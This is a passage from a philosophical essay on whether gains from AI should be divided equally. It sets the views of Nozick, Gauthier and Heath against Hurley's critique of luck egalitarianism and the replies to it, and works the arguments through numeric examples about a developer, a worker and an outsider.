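An egalitarian can grant the point about cinemas and reply that the presumption of equality applies to shared institutions, even if not to private choices. People may spend their money where they like, but a state that taxes everyone and enforces everyone's contracts needs a reason to favour some of them. Nozick agrees that the presumption is most plausible where a single body treats everyone and has no right to act on a whim, and that modern governments are such bodies. But people get most of what they hold from one another, through sales, wages and gifts. Nozick thinks nobody distributes wealth in a free society, any more than anybody distributes husbands and wives. If a woman turns down a suitor for a cleverer and better-looking man, who did nothing to earn his brains or looks, the rejected suitor can't demand cosmetic surgery at public expense.

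Nozick also asks why Rawls applies his principles only to the basic structure. If a principle gives unacceptable results in small cases, he argues, one cannot rescue it just by saying it covers only large ones. His example is a society that helps its worst-off members by moving eyes from the sighted to the blind. Rawls would answer that the basic liberties come first and protect people's bodies.

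The egalitarian's reply still holds for at least some rules. Voluntary exchange depends on rules about who owns what, and governments have to choose some of them, such as how long a patent lasts. An inventor takes nothing from people who would never have had the invention otherwise, but a patent does restrict anyone who later makes it independently. Nozick therefore suggests that patents should last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken. Somebody still has to pick the number of years, and any number will favour some people over others. In another footnote, he even allows that equality might settle details of a law that would otherwise be arbitrary, though this is a much smaller role for equality than dividing 90 units into three.

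### Manna and production

Nozick finds equal division plausible in one situation. If a pie appeared that nobody had any special claim to, and everyone had to agree on how to divide it, equal slices would be the obvious proposal, barring threats. If goods fell from heaven like manna, in amounts that depended on how people agreed to divide them, the difference principle would be plausible too. But ordinary goods have makers, who bought the materials, hired the help and did the work. As Nozick puts it, "Things come into the world already attached to people having entitlements over them."

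Nozick compares the original position to a meeting of students who have taken an examination but don't know their marks. If asked to divide the total marks among themselves, they would probably give everyone the same, and would almost certainly not arrive at the marks the examiner gave. That agreement is sensible for people who don't know who wrote what, but it is a poor guide to what each paper is worth. Nozick thinks that people behind a veil of ignorance will likewise treat whatever they are dividing as if it had fallen from heaven like manna.

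A supporter of Rawls might answer that an economy's output is a joint product that nobody can separate into individual contributions. Nozick replies that the difference principle allows incentive payments, so anyone applying it must be able to tell whose work adds to the output. In the incentive variant, raising the developer's gain from 20 to 40 raises the total from 60 to 90, so the developer's extra effort evidently makes a difference of 30. But that doesn't show that the developer alone produced the 30. If the larger system also needs extra effort from the worker, the group would lose the same 30 if the worker refused, and nobody can credit all of it to both of them.

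Freiman explains why intuitions about manna and cake may not carry over to production. He distinguishes static conditions, in which people divide a fixed stock of goods once and did not produce it together, from dynamic conditions, in which they produce and distribute goods over time. Races, playing fields and lotteries are also fixed-sum. A head start in a race comes at the expense of the runners behind, so a prioritarian will want equal starting places just as an egalitarian will. In production, however, other people's advantages can help you. A castaway who gathers berries would rather share the island with a gifted fisherman than a hopeless one, because the two can trade.

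Egalitarians have often used static examples. The legal philosopher Bruce Ackerman imagined space explorers who find manna, and Cohen imagined campers disgusted with Sylvia, who finds an apple tree and claims it. Freiman agrees that equal division seems right in such cases. If Margo gets a grain of manna that Ned could have had, Ned is worse off and nobody can give him a reason for it. But if Margo can use the grain to produce more, and some of the increase reaches Ned, we can give him a reason.

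Since the examples leave out production, they show only that equality is right when nothing else counts, not that it usually outweighs reasons based on production. An example with just as little detail would support a different default. If all we know is that Omega, the worst-off person in a society, has more under one distribution than under another, most of us would choose the one that gives Omega more.

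Cohen does have an example that involves production, in which a camper catches more fish than the others and wants a larger share of them. He expects most people to hate the idea. Freiman cites the political theorist David Miller, who reviewed surveys and found that people tend to think that if two people try equally hard, the one who achieves more deserves more.

### Sharing only what cooperation adds

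Nozick complains that Rawls doesn't distinguish between dividing everything people have when they cooperate and dividing only the surplus, which is what they have beyond the sum of what each could get alone. If the three people would have 10, 4 and 1 without cooperating, the surplus is the gain of 90. Nozick doesn't recommend equal shares of either amount. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) builds a theory of justice around the surplus.

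Gauthier regards justice as the terms on which rational people would agree to cooperate. He thinks they have no duty to make one another equal before they cooperate. He imagines sixteen Robinson Crusoes, each on a separate island, who differ in cleverness, strength, energy and the resources of their islands. After years alone, they learn of one another and find that sea currents can carry goods between the islands but don't allow trade. Gauthier denies that justice requires the prosperous Crusoes to send goods until everyone has the same.

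Joseph Heath, in *On the Scope of Egalitarian Justice* (2006), defends this narrow scope for equality, although he admits that not everyone shares the intuition about the islands. He also imagines Earth making radio contact with a civilisation whose planet has half our resources. Heath thinks shipping them a quarter of ours would go beyond what duty requires.

His example of a surplus involves two savers, one with $100 and the other with $900, and an account that pays 5% on deposits of at least $1,000. Together they earn $50 a year. Gauthier would give them $25 each, though Heath suspects that most people would give $45 to the larger saver. Barry's objection to theories like Gauthier's was that people with more power will insist on more, so the larger saver would demand $45 or pull out. Heath answers that the smaller saver can make the same threat just as credibly, since neither earns anything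 without the other. But he assumes that no other savers are available, whereas a developer who could hire any of a thousand workers has little to fear if one threatens to leave.

Gauthier's rule for dividing a surplus is called minimax relative concession. Each person claims the most they could get without driving the others away, and then gives up some fraction of that claim. The rule selects the division that minimizes the largest fraction anyone gives up. If the system needs all three people, each can claim the whole 90. Each then gives up two thirds of that claim and gets 30.

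Suppose instead that the developer and the worker could gain 45 without the outsider, whose data adds the other 45. The outsider can now claim only 45, because the other two would leave if they got less than 45 between them. The rule requires everyone to give up the same proportion of their claim, here 60%, so the developer and the worker get 36 each and the outsider gets 18.

| What produces the gain of 90 | Developer | Worker | Outsider |
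|---|---|---|---|
| All three are necessary | 40 (+30) | 34 (+30) | 31 (+30) |
| Developer and worker can gain 45, and the outsider adds 45 | 46 (+36) | 40 (+36) | 19 (+18) |
| Developer and worker are necessary, and the outsider adds nothing | 55 (+45) | 49 (+45) | 1 (+0) |
| Developer can gain 60 alone, the worker adds 30, and the outsider adds nothing | 85 (+75) | 19 (+15) | 1 (+0) |

In the bottom row, the developer keeps the first 60, whether or not they deserve the talent behind it, because they could have gained it alone. Only the remaining 30 is surplus.

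Gauthier does limit what talented people can charge when they cooperate, as Eric Mack discusses in *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* (1992). Economic rent is the part of a payment beyond what was needed to bring a service to market. Gauthier denies that people have a right to rent from the scarcity of their skills, since that scarcity is an accident from their point of view. If the developer would build the full system for a gain of 40 but holds out for 44, the extra 4 is rent and goes into the surplus.

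Mack records the objection that people often learn a skill because they expect it to be scarce. He also describes entrepreneurs' profits as rent on knowledge that others lack, perhaps only temporarily. Much of the profit from AI would presumably be of that kind, so Gauthier's theory might require more sharing than the bottom row suggests.

The outcome of a bargain depends on what people could have had without cooperating. Percy Lehning warns in *Right Constraints?* that bargaining is likely to pass on any unfairness in that starting position. *Liberties, Not Rights*, an article on Gauthier and Nozick, argues that Gauthier fails to derive property rights from his own principles, which give people wide liberties to use physical materials but few rights to stop others from interfering.

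Heath also objects to Gauthier's assumption that people respect one another's property before any bargain, which gives the poor no credit for not stealing. Heath follows Thomas Hobbes in counting this restraint as cooperation. On this view, the outsider in the last two rows does contribute something, because the developer's wealth is safe only if others leave it alone. Heath thinks this can justify a basic minimum for everyone, but not full compensation for natural disadvantages. He also counts the gains from specialisation, and notes that today's productivity depends on capital inherited from earlier generations. If all of this is cooperation, very few developers could gain 60 alone.

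Heath keeps the scope narrow partly because compensating people for every natural disadvantage might use up most of what a society produces, or require forcing talented people to work. He also imagines a disabled person saying "it's not my fault" to a lawyer for society, who answers that it isn't her clients' fault either. Other principles, such as insurance against misfortune or a duty to help people in need, might cover those who can't contribute.

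### Are the gains from AI produced or found?

The argument for treating AI gains as produced is that somebody had to build the systems. Investors risked their money, engineers spent years acquiring their skills, and firms paid for chips and electricity. The books and websites used in training had existed for years without producing anything similar, and they remain available to others after training. Nozick describes a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. The researcher leaves nobody worse off, because others can get the same chemicals. Nozick also would not make the developer compensate the worker for the 3 in wages lost to automation, since his limits on acquisition do not cover losses from competition. On this view the 90 has owners from the start, so no default division is needed.

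However, Nozick holds that makers are entitled to their product provided they bought or contracted for everything in it that belonged to someone else. If a firm trained its system on other people's property without permission, his principle for correcting past injustice would apply. But it would favour the people whose work the firm used, rather than everyone equally. An outsider who had written ten of the books would have a larger claim than a neighbour who had written none.

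The case for treating the gains as found is stronger when it relies on knowledge that no living person produced. The developer inherited language, mathematics and centuries of science, and no living person seems to have a better claim to these than any other. Supporters of public ownership make a political version of this argument. Nozick cites an estimate that unimproved land and raw materials account for at most 5% of US national income, which suggests that very little wealth is like manna. But the estimate leaves out inherited knowledge, and including it could raise the figure a great deal.

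But knowledge, unlike manna, doesn't run out when someone uses it. The developer can say that everyone already has mathematics and is free to build something with it. If the outsider answers that few people have the money or ability to do so, the complaint is about unequal wealth and talent, and no longer about common knowledge.

Sharing the inherited part of the gain equally and leaving the rest to the developer would require knowing how much was inherited. If 60 of the 90 came from inherited knowledge, the three would finish with 60, 24 and 21. If only 30 did, they would finish with 80, 14 and 11. It is hard to see what could settle the figure, because there would be no gain without the knowledge and perhaps none without the developer. Separating chosen from unchosen gains raises a similar difficulty.

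Nozick also discusses a case between finding and making, in which someone discovers a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. Nobody is worse off at first, but as time passes it becomes more likely that others would have found it, and he suggests this might limit the finder's rights. AI firms working on similar systems at the same time may be in a similar position. Suppose the 90 arrives at 10 a year for nine years, and a rival would have built the same system one year later. If Nozick's rule of thumb for patents applied, the developer's exclusive right would cover only the first 10. Competition would decide who got the other 80, and the shares would be equal only by coincidence.

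Even if the whole 90 were manna, equal shares wouldn't necessarily follow. The three might prefer to divide it according to need, which Rawls thought was a natural way to share an unexpected gift.

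## Hurley: removing luck does not single out a distribution

An egalitarian who accepts that nobody deserves the gain of 90 might argue for sharing it equally because any other division would leave people's fortunes to luck. Cohen sometimes wrote as if this were his own reason. He says that people object to distribution by inborn ability because they think it makes "a person's fate depend too much on sheer luck" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Susan Hurley thought that no argument of this kind could work. She criticised it in *Luck and Equality*, a 2001 symposium with Arneson, and at greater length in chapter 6 of her book *Justice, Luck, and Knowledge* (2003). Her target is the luck-neutralizing aim, which is to remove the influence of luck on what people have.

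Hurley distinguishes two ways an egalitarian might use the aim of neutralizing luck. One is to specify what egalitarianism "is and what it demands". The other is to justify it, by giving people who don't yet accept equality a reason to prefer egalitarian theories to their rivals. Someone who already favours equality, but can't choose between gains of 30 each and final holdings of 35 each, needs a specification, while someone who wonders why the developer shouldn't keep all the gains needs a justification. Hurley thinks the aim provides neither, though her test is modest. According to *How Interesting is the “Boring Problem” for Luck Egalitarianism?* (Lang, 2015), she asks only whether the aim favours relatively equal distributions, at least as a default.

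### The barren island

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her argument with two people who live alone on separate small islands, one fertile and one arid. Suppose the fertile island yields 20 sacks of grain a year and the arid one yields 4. Neither islander is responsible for the soil, so the gap of 16 sacks is entirely a matter of luck. An egalitarian outsider then dumps a shipload of fertilizer on the arid island, which raises its yield to 20.

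The islanders are now equal, but luck has no less influence on their harvests. The second islander controlled neither the soil that limited their harvest to 4 nor the ship that raised it to 20. It would also have been luck if the ship had carried enough fertilizer to raise the harvest to 40, or if a storm had ruined the fertile island and left both islanders with 4. Someone who wanted only to reduce the influence of luck would have no reason to prefer any of these outcomes to the others.

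The fallacy is to infer that because people are not responsible for a difference, they would be responsible for its absence, when they may be responsible for neither. "Equalities can be just as much a matter of luck as inequalities," Hurley writes, in a passage quoted by The Mises Review's *The Politics of Good Fortune* (2003). Richard Arneson, a philosopher who has defended luck egalitarianism, agreed in his half of the symposium that this inference fails. He thought one could give it up and still hold that, if it is bad for some people to be worse off than others, it is worse when the cause is luck beyond their control. But that view assumes that the inequality is bad.

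The claim that everything is luck doesn't help the egalitarian either. If nobody is responsible for anything, nobody is responsible for an equal outcome, so the wish to remove luck is no reason to prefer it. Hurley thinks people are responsible for a good deal. According to Rigstad's review of *Justice, Luck, and Knowledge*, she holds that responsibility depends on how an action actually came about, and in particular on whether the person was responding to reasons. On her account, it doesn't require control over the causes of the action or the ability to have done something else.

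The objection to the inference doesn't depend on that account. Many theories of justice give responsibility a role without specifying what it is. Hurley called this relying on a "black box of responsibility", a phrase that *Justice and the Grey Box of Responsibility* takes up. On any view of responsibility, showing that people are not responsible for an inequality doesn't settle whether they would be responsible for an equality.

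Hurley says that neutralizing luck means giving people what they are responsible for, and she concludes that "there is no inherent connection between equality and neutralizing luck". Taken literally, her formula would give the 90 units gained from AI to no one if nobody is responsible for any of them, because anyone who received some would hold something they aren't responsible for. The three people would go back to 10, 4 and 1 or, if those holdings were luck as well, to nothing. In the second case they would be equal, but not in the way that people who want to share the gain have in mind.

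Ordinary judgments about chance also suggest that luck is the wrong thing to object to. Rigstad points out that a coin toss can be an ideally fair way to settle who gets something, especially between people who are otherwise equally placed. Barry imagined a caste society that assigns babies to castes by a fair lottery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the lottery would make such a society any less unjust. Luck decides the result in both cases, so the objection to the second must be to the castes. Rigstad argues that, from Rawls's point of view, inborn talents are an unfair basis for distribution because they put people in unequal starting positions, not because they are products of luck.

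### Bad luck compared with what?

A natural objection is that the person on the arid island is obviously the unlucky one. In the Mises Review's version, the basketball player Michael Jordan is surely lucky and the reviewer is not, so a transfer from Jordan to the reviewer takes from the lucky and gives to the unlucky. Hurley allows that people may speak this way, but she asks whether they are comparing a person's luck with what other people have or with what the same person might have had. She thinks each answer leads to trouble, and she calls the choice between them the luck-neutralizing dilemma. Lippert-Rasmussen (2005), in *Hurley on egalitarianism and the luck-neutralizing aim*, argues that removing bad luck is a better foundation for equality than removing luck in general.

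Suppose bad luck means having less than others when what everyone has is a matter of luck. Removing bad luck then leads to equality, but only because the definition measures luck from an equal benchmark. Under equal shares of the gain, the developer finishes with 40 and the outsider with 31, so the outsider's bad luck is having 9 less through no choice of their own. Calling this gap unjust because it is bad luck amounts to little more than calling it unjust because the outsider has less. Hurley objects that such an argument "just helps itself to the goal of equality".

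People with other benchmarks could do the same. A utilitarian might define bad luck as having less than one would if society maximised total welfare, and a follower of Nozick might define it as having less than one is entitled to. Each could then claim that only their own principle removes bad luck.

The economist John Roemer's theory of equal opportunity shows how this can happen. Roemer wants to reward effort, and he counts as luck any inequality that doesn't come from unequal effort, so matching rewards to effort removes luck by definition. Hurley objects that Roemer hasn't shown that a person's position after the redistribution would not be a matter of luck for her. Rigstad thinks they are partly talking past each other, since Roemer uses "luck" in a special sense. Rigstad seems right, but this doesn't support arguing from luck to a pattern of distribution, because Roemer starts with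 the pattern and uses it to decide what counts as luck.

Now suppose bad luck means having less than one might have had. This reading doesn't assume equality, but it requires some way to choose among the things that might have happened. The person on the arid island might have landed on the fertile one, on a worse one, or on one with a gold mine. Hurley argues that to remove this kind of luck, we would have to know what people would be responsible for instead if everything they aren't responsible for were taken away. She thinks the answer is often "simply indeterminate". With the developer's gift for mathematics, the outsider might have built the same AI system, proved theorems in a badly paid university post, or lost everything at poker. Knowing more about the outsider's actual life wouldn't necessarily settle which.

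The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a simple example in which four people have 80 units to divide, and talent is a matter of luck but effort isn't.

| Person | Talent | Effort | Actual reward | Reward matched to effort | Effort if talent were reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Low | Low | 10 | 17.5 | High |
| Beatrice | High | High | 30 | 22.5 | Low |
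| Claude | Low | High | 20 | 22.5 | High |
| Dorothy | High | Low | 20 | 17.5 | Low |

Even when we know exactly who tried hard, the aim of removing luck doesn't determine how much more they should receive. If we ignore the last column, Adam and Dorothy should get equal rewards because they made the same effort, and Beatrice and Claude should get equal rewards for the same reason. Rewards of 17.5 and 22.5 achieve this, but so would 15 and 25, which would also keep the premium of 10 that high effort actually earned in this group. The encyclopedia accepts that other luck-neutralizing distributions may exist.

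The last column makes the problem harder, because Adam's and Beatrice's efforts depend on their talents. Adam differs from Beatrice only in his bad luck in lacking talent. One response is to reward people for their average effort with and without talent, which would put Claude first, Adam and Beatrice level in the middle, and Dorothy last. But Beatrice worked as hard as Claude, and would get less only because she would have worked less without talent. Hurley's own account of responsibility looks to the actual causes of what people do, so it is hard to see why what Beatrice would have done should count against her.

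Knowing what people would have had under different luck wouldn't guarantee equality either. Suppose that with the developer's advantages, the worker and the outsider would each have had 70, the developer's share under the proportional rule. Giving all three 70 would take 210 units, and there are only 105. If the amounts were instead 60, 30 and 15, they would add up to 105 but would not be equal. As Lang explains Hurley's point, there is no particular reason to think that removing this kind of luck from people's lives would produce anything recognisably egalitarian.

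Comparisons with what might have been also assume that the same person could have had different talents. Rawls's picture of a natural lottery encourages this assumption, but Hurley thinks the picture is misleading if taken literally. Someone who buys a lottery ticket exists before the draw and would still exist after losing. A literal natural lottery would need "bare selves" to enter it, but nobody exists before they have any characteristics. On a common view of personal identity, a person could only have developed from the particular sperm and egg that they did develop from. If so, nobody can complain that they might have come from a luckier pair.

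The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutive Luck* accepts this observation but argues that it doesn't defeat Rawls's idea. Genes that affect a person's abilities can change before or after conception, even if the sperm and egg are the same. Whether a characteristic counts as a talent also depends on the society a person lives in. With the same genes, the developer might have grown up somewhere that had no use for mathematics. So it makes sense to call the developer lucky, and Rawls can keep the lottery as a metaphor. However, this reply adds to the lives a person might have led, and Hurley's difficulty was how to choose among them.

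### What to redistribute and how to redistribute it

In the abstract for her symposium with Arneson, Hurley says that luck and responsibility can help determine what justice requires people to redistribute, usually called the "currency". But she denies that anyone can derive from this how to redistribute it, usually called the "pattern".

If all 90 units of the gain are due to luck, then all 90 are available for redistribution, and the developer can't claim a share by being responsible for part of the gain. But all three rules from the opening example divide the same 90 units. Nobody is responsible for the 30, 34 or 6 units that the outsider would gain under these rules, so attributing the gain to luck doesn't favour one rule over another.

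The same problem remains if only part of the gain is due to luck. Suppose the developer is responsible for 30 of the 90, perhaps through years of extra work, and nobody is responsible for the other 60. The developer keeps the 30, but we still have to decide how to divide the 60.

| Rule for the 60 units of luck | Developer | Worker | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the 60 | 60 | 24 | 21 |
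| Raise the lowest holdings | 40 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| In proportion to prior holdings | 80 | 20 | 5 |

In all three rows the developer gets full credit for the 30, yet the outsider's final holding varies from 5 to 32.5. Sharing the luck equally requires a further premise. Cohen agreed that removing luck does not justify equality, though he denied that this damaged his view.

Hurley has another reason for thinking that responsibility can't supply a pattern. A judgment about responsibility concerns one person and what that person has or does, whereas a pattern relates the holdings of several people. Suppose the worker is fully responsible for having 4 and the developer is fully responsible for having 10. Neither is responsible for the gap of 6, because neither controlled what the other earned. If every gap that nobody is responsible for were unjust, even the inequalities that luck egalitarians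 want to allow would be unjust.

She calls this the Boring Problem, and thinks a luck egalitarian can easily answer it by saying that the gap doesn't matter as long as each person is responsible for their own position. Lang, himself a critic of luck egalitarianism, takes the problem much more seriously. If all that matters is that people are responsible for what they have, it is hard to find anything egalitarian in the view. Suppose two people each have 4, one by choice and the other by luck. Now suppose the lucky one has 10 instead. Both situations include a person who isn't responsible for what they have, so the principle counts against both, although only the second is unequal. Splitting the gap so that both people have the same would be no better, because the person who made the more profitable choice would lose half the benefit whenever someone else made a less profitable one.

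Lang adds a baseline, called N. In his view, luck egalitarians should require that whatever a person has above or below N comes from that person's own choices, and should stop worrying about the gaps between people. If N is 20, someone who cannot earn anything receives 20. Two others may earn 25 and 30 through their own choices, and neither the first person nor the one with 25 has a complaint. The common baseline is the egalitarian part of this version of the theory. Lang defends having a baseline by arguing that people reasonably care what they are entitled to before anyone's choices take effect.

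This still leaves the level of N to settle. The philosopher Saul Smilansky argued that luck egalitarians would have to set it at the highest income anyone earns. Otherwise, a severely disabled person who can't work would be poorer than Bill Gates through no choice of their own. But with N that high, everyone who worked would have to help pay an income as large as Gates's to everyone who couldn't, while usually earning far less themselves. Smilansky thought this absurd. Lang avoids this result by allowing a lower baseline, but then something other than the distinction between choice and luck has to determine how low it can be.

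Opponents of redistribution have welcomed Hurley's argument. The Mises Review, the journal of a libertarian institute, praises her for demolishing the leading egalitarian theories. It credits the economist Murray Rothbard with grasping her main insight in 1970, when he wrote that no one can say how luck is distributed and that "redistribution" therefore has no justification. Rothbard's conclusion goes much further than hers. If the market left the developer with 103 and the others with 1 each, that division would be as much a matter of luck as an equal division of 35 each. Hurley's argument removes one reason for changing the market division without giving a reason to keep it.

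### Removing bias instead of luck

In an earlier essay, *Justice without Constitutive Luck* (1993), Hurley writes that her arguments "move within the compass of egalitarian concern" and are not meant to win over people who have no sympathy with it. She was looking for an aim that would support egalitarian results better than removing luck does, and she thought such an aim would have a better claim to be what egalitarianism is fundamentally about. This is a reasonable way to improve a theory one already finds attractive, but it is much less help in deciding whether equality should be the default in the first place.

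Hurley settled on the aim of removing bias from people's judgments about justice. She treats justice as a matter of knowledge, so people can be right or wrong about its principles, and agreeing on a set of rules doesn't make the rules just. Self-interest is then a source of error. A developer who would get 70 under the proportional rule may sincerely find the arguments for it persuasive, while an outsider who would get 7 may sincerely find them weak. To guard against this, Hurley asks what people would believe about justice behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

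Luck egalitarians object when talent influences what people have, whereas Hurley objects when people's knowledge of their own talent influences what they believe about justice. People without that bias could, in principle, approve of rules under which the talented do very well.

To get from unbiased judgment to a particular distribution, Hurley needs to say how people behind the veil would choose. In Harsanyi's case for maximising the average, they assume an equal chance of ending up in any position. Hurley rejects this assumption because people who calculate their chances of gain are still letting the prospect of gain affect their beliefs. She thinks such a bias can distort beliefs even if it affects everyone equally.

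She replaces the calculation with a moderate aversion to uncertainty. As The Mises Review explains the argument, people behind the veil want to know what everyone will get. They would know this if the basic goods that people need to flourish were distributed equally, but not if people got what they earned, because nobody behind the veil knows what they are able to earn. They therefore prefer equality to rewards for merit. But because their aversion is only moderate, they accept inequalities that increase the total stock of goods, provided that the level of the worst off is "kept as high as possible". The result is close to Rawls's difference principle and to the maximin rule.

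The notes to *Justice without Constitutive Luck* cite a 1961 paper by Daniel Ellsberg, who gave a famous illustration of aversion to uncertainty. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the prize is for drawing a red ball or a black one. They can't consistently believe that the second urn has both fewer red balls and fewer black ones, so they seem to dislike not knowing the odds.

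Ellsberg suggested a rule for such choices, which scores each option as

ρ × (best estimate of the average result) + (1 − ρ) × (worst result),

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much confidence a person has in the estimate. With full confidence, ρ is 1 and the person maximises the average. With none, ρ is 0 and the person follows maximin. Hurley's notes draw on Ellsberg for the claim that radical ignorance removes the basis for the trade-offs that would soften maximin, which amounts to saying that ρ should be at or near 0 behind the veil.

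Suppose the three positions are equally likely on the best estimate. The distribution of 45, 30 and 30 then scores 30 + 5ρ, and the distribution of 75, 28 and 28 scores about 28 + 15.7ρ. The first scores higher only when ρ is below roughly 0.19. So in this example the rule ranks the distribution that is better for the worst off higher only if people have very little confidence that they are equally likely to occupy each position. An equal division of 25 each scores 25 for any ρ, which is lower than both.

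David Gordon, who wrote the review in The Mises Review, accepts that many people are moderately averse to uncertainty, but objects that this is "a mere preference" and that Hurley hasn't argued that anyone ought to have it. He asks why, if justice is a matter of truth, we should discover it by finding out what people would prefer when ignorant. He wishes she had argued about justice directly, as she does about responsibility.

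This seems to me the most serious weakness in her theory, because the preference determines the distribution. Removing bias limits what people may know while they deliberate, but people with the same limited knowledge can still choose differently. Those who don't mind uncertainty could choose the highest average. It is also unclear whether the aversion is rational. The economist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that anyone can turn the second urn into an even bet by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. People behind the veil could similarly imagine a fair draw for places in society, which would bring back the equal chances that Hurley wants to exclude. She had discussed Raiffa's argument in her earlier work.

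Even if we grant the aversion, her rule doesn't give exact shares until someone decides which incentives people can reasonably expect. Rigstad calls this decision the "incentive parameter" and explains that Hurley sets it partly by using a theory of responsibility. If the developer can reasonably expect a gain of 40 for building the full system, the most the outsider can gain is 25. If the developer can't reasonably expect more than a third of the 90, the outsider's gain could be 30. Matravers, in *Just deserts come with a topping of luck*, complains that Hurley argues only from a theory of responsibility to a theory of justice. Another tradition, which he associates with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, starts from how people hold one another responsible. On that approach, we might have to decide what the developer may fairly ask for before we could say what the developer is responsible for.

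## Replies to Hurley: sharing equally what no one is responsible for

Several luck egalitarians, including Cohen and Shlomi Segall, think Hurley misdescribed their aim. They can grant that the fertilizer which evened out the two islands' harvests was as much a matter of luck as the soil. They want to remove luck's effect on the differences between people, and the fertilizer did that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this aim with affirmative action. A university that favours women in admissions may say the policy neutralizes sexist discrimination, even though the discrimination continues. The university means only that men no longer get more places because of that discrimination.

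This reply answers the charge of confusion, but it takes equality for granted. Luck explains the islanders' harvests both before and after the fertilizer arrives. Anyone who objects only to the unequal harvests must already think that inequality, unlike equality, needs a justification. The encyclopedia accepts this. On its reading, equality is the moral default, and luck only helps to explain which departures from equality are acceptable.

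In his 2006 reply to Hurley, Cohen conceded that the aim of removing luck can't be the argument for egalitarianism, because it is part of what defines the view. He thought the same was true of utilitarianism and the aim of promoting utility. But he rejected Hurley's other claim, that the aim of removing luck can't even help to specify what egalitarians believe. He objected to luck because he thought it unfair when people's holdings didn't reflect their choices, and he came to think that equal holdings could be unfair for the same reason.

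### Who gets the fish?

Segall disagrees with Cohen about equal holdings. Albertsen and Midtgaard (2014), in *Unjust Equalities*, discuss Segall's example of two survivors on a desert island. Prudent fishes and ends up with 20 units of welfare, while Lazy lies on the beach and has 10. A big fish then washes up beside Lazy and raises him to 20. Segall sees nothing unjust in this, because he objects to luck only when it leaves one person worse off than another. Albertsen and Midtgaard would split the benefit of the fish, so that Lazy has 15 and Prudent has 25. They think Prudent otherwise bears part of the burden of Lazy's decision to rest.

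If the fish had washed up beside Prudent, she would have had 30 and Lazy 10. Segall would then agree that they should finish with 25 and 15. So on his view, whether justice requires sharing the fish depends on whom it washes up beside, which is an odd result for a theory meant to limit the influence of luck. One advantage of his view is that it fits more easily with a guarantee of basic needs for people who have been reckless. Albertsen and Midtgaard accept that such a guarantee may be right, but they would defend it with a value other than equality.

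Even if luck should not affect differences in what people have, it doesn't follow that they should share its benefits equally. Vallentyne (2003), in *Brute Luck Equality and Desert*, shows this with an example. Deserving goes fishing and catches nothing, while Undeserving lies on the beach and finds a fish worth 10. Equal sharing would give them 5 each. But suppose Deserving's choice to go fishing makes her deserve 10, and Undeserving deserves nothing. A rule that matches benefits to desert would give Deserving the whole fish. This rule also removes luck's effect on who gets what, since she would receive the 10 whoever found the fish.

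He makes the same point about gifts. A government could leave earnings alone and share out all the gifts equally, or it could divide everyone's total income in proportion to their earnings. Under either policy, two people with the same earnings end up with the same income, no matter who received the gifts.

The same choice arises with the gains from AI. Suppose the developer, the worker and the outsider are responsible for 30, 10 and 5 of the 90 units, and the other 45 are due to luck.

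| | Developer | Worker | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain each is responsible for | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Each keeps that, and they share the other 45 equally | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| They divide all 90 in proportion to it | 60 | 20 | 10 |

Neither rule depends on who was lucky, but the outsider gets twice as much under equal sharing as under the proportional rule. An outsider who was responsible for nothing would get at least 15 under equal sharing and nothing under the proportional rule.

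Vallentyne suggests preferring equal sharing because people should generally get the results they could reasonably expect from their choices. In his example, two people can choose between 0 and 100, and two luckier people can choose between 100 and 200. Taking a fixed 50 from each lucky person and giving 50 to each unlucky one lets all four choose between 50 and 150. The better choice is still worth 100 more than the other, as everyone expected. The proportional rule in the table interferes with such expectations because it gives people two units for each one they are responsible for.

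But this is only a reason to make the transfer the same whatever people choose. A transfer of 20 would also have left the better choice worth 100 more. The figure of 50 comes from the aim of giving all four equally good options, which respect for expectations doesn't justify.

### Bad luck and full control

Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that egalitarians should aim to remove bad luck. Unlike removing luck in general, this aim gives them a reason to prefer the fertilizer to a storm that cuts both harvests to 4. He argues that the aim doesn't simply assume equality, so Hurley hasn't shown that it can't support equality without begging the question. He adds that she doesn't claim to have shown this.

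So the argument still has to be made, and anyone who makes it has to explain when luck counts as bad. If luck is bad when it leaves a person with less than others, Hurley's dilemma returns. It could instead be bad when it leaves a person with too little to live on. If a person needs 10 units to live on, the worker is short by 6 and the outsider by 9. Removing bad luck would then take 15 of the 90 units and give no guidance on how to divide the other 75.

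A more ambitious defence tries to derive equality from the idea of control. If a person's position is to owe nothing to luck, it must depend entirely on their own choices. On this view, that requires them to be able to reach every level of wealth in their society. Giving everyone this control gives them all the same opportunities, so equality is a by-product of the control and not the aim.

Scarcity complicates the argument, because three people can't all have 70 when there are only 105 units. The defence therefore counts a level as available only if society could offer it to everybody, which here rules out anything above 35. This differs from simply requiring equality, since a supporter would also object to a government that held everyone to 20 when it could offer everyone 35.

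Still, the argument depends heavily on the restriction. Closing off the option of 70 may free some wealth for the other two. When it doesn't, it takes control from the developer without giving any to anyone else. If control were all that mattered, it would be hard to see why a society should close an option just because only one person could use it. Fairness among the three would explain it, but that is close to what the argument was supposed to establish. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports equal opportunities, so people who choose differently may still end up with different amounts.

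### Keep what you are responsible for and share the rest

Cohen's 2006 reply also contains an argument, quoted in a note by Stark, that looks much more like a rule for dividing a windfall. Cohen supposes that we could separate the goods people are responsible for from all other goods. He argues that if it is fair for people to keep what they are responsible for, and only that, the same idea of fairness requires dividing everything else equally. Any other division would benefit people "in disaccord with their exercises of responsibility".

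Samuel Freeman made a similar argument on behalf of luck egalitarians, although he doesn't read Rawls as one of them. As Stark reports it, Freeman assumes that everyone's natural endowments are equally a matter of luck. Since we should treat like cases alike, the argument goes, we should share equally what those endowments produce instead of leaving it with whoever has the talent.

Suppose the developer is responsible for part of the gain, c, and no one else is responsible for any of it. The developer keeps c and receives a third of the remainder, for a total of 30 + 2c/3. The worker and the outsider each receive 30 − c/3.

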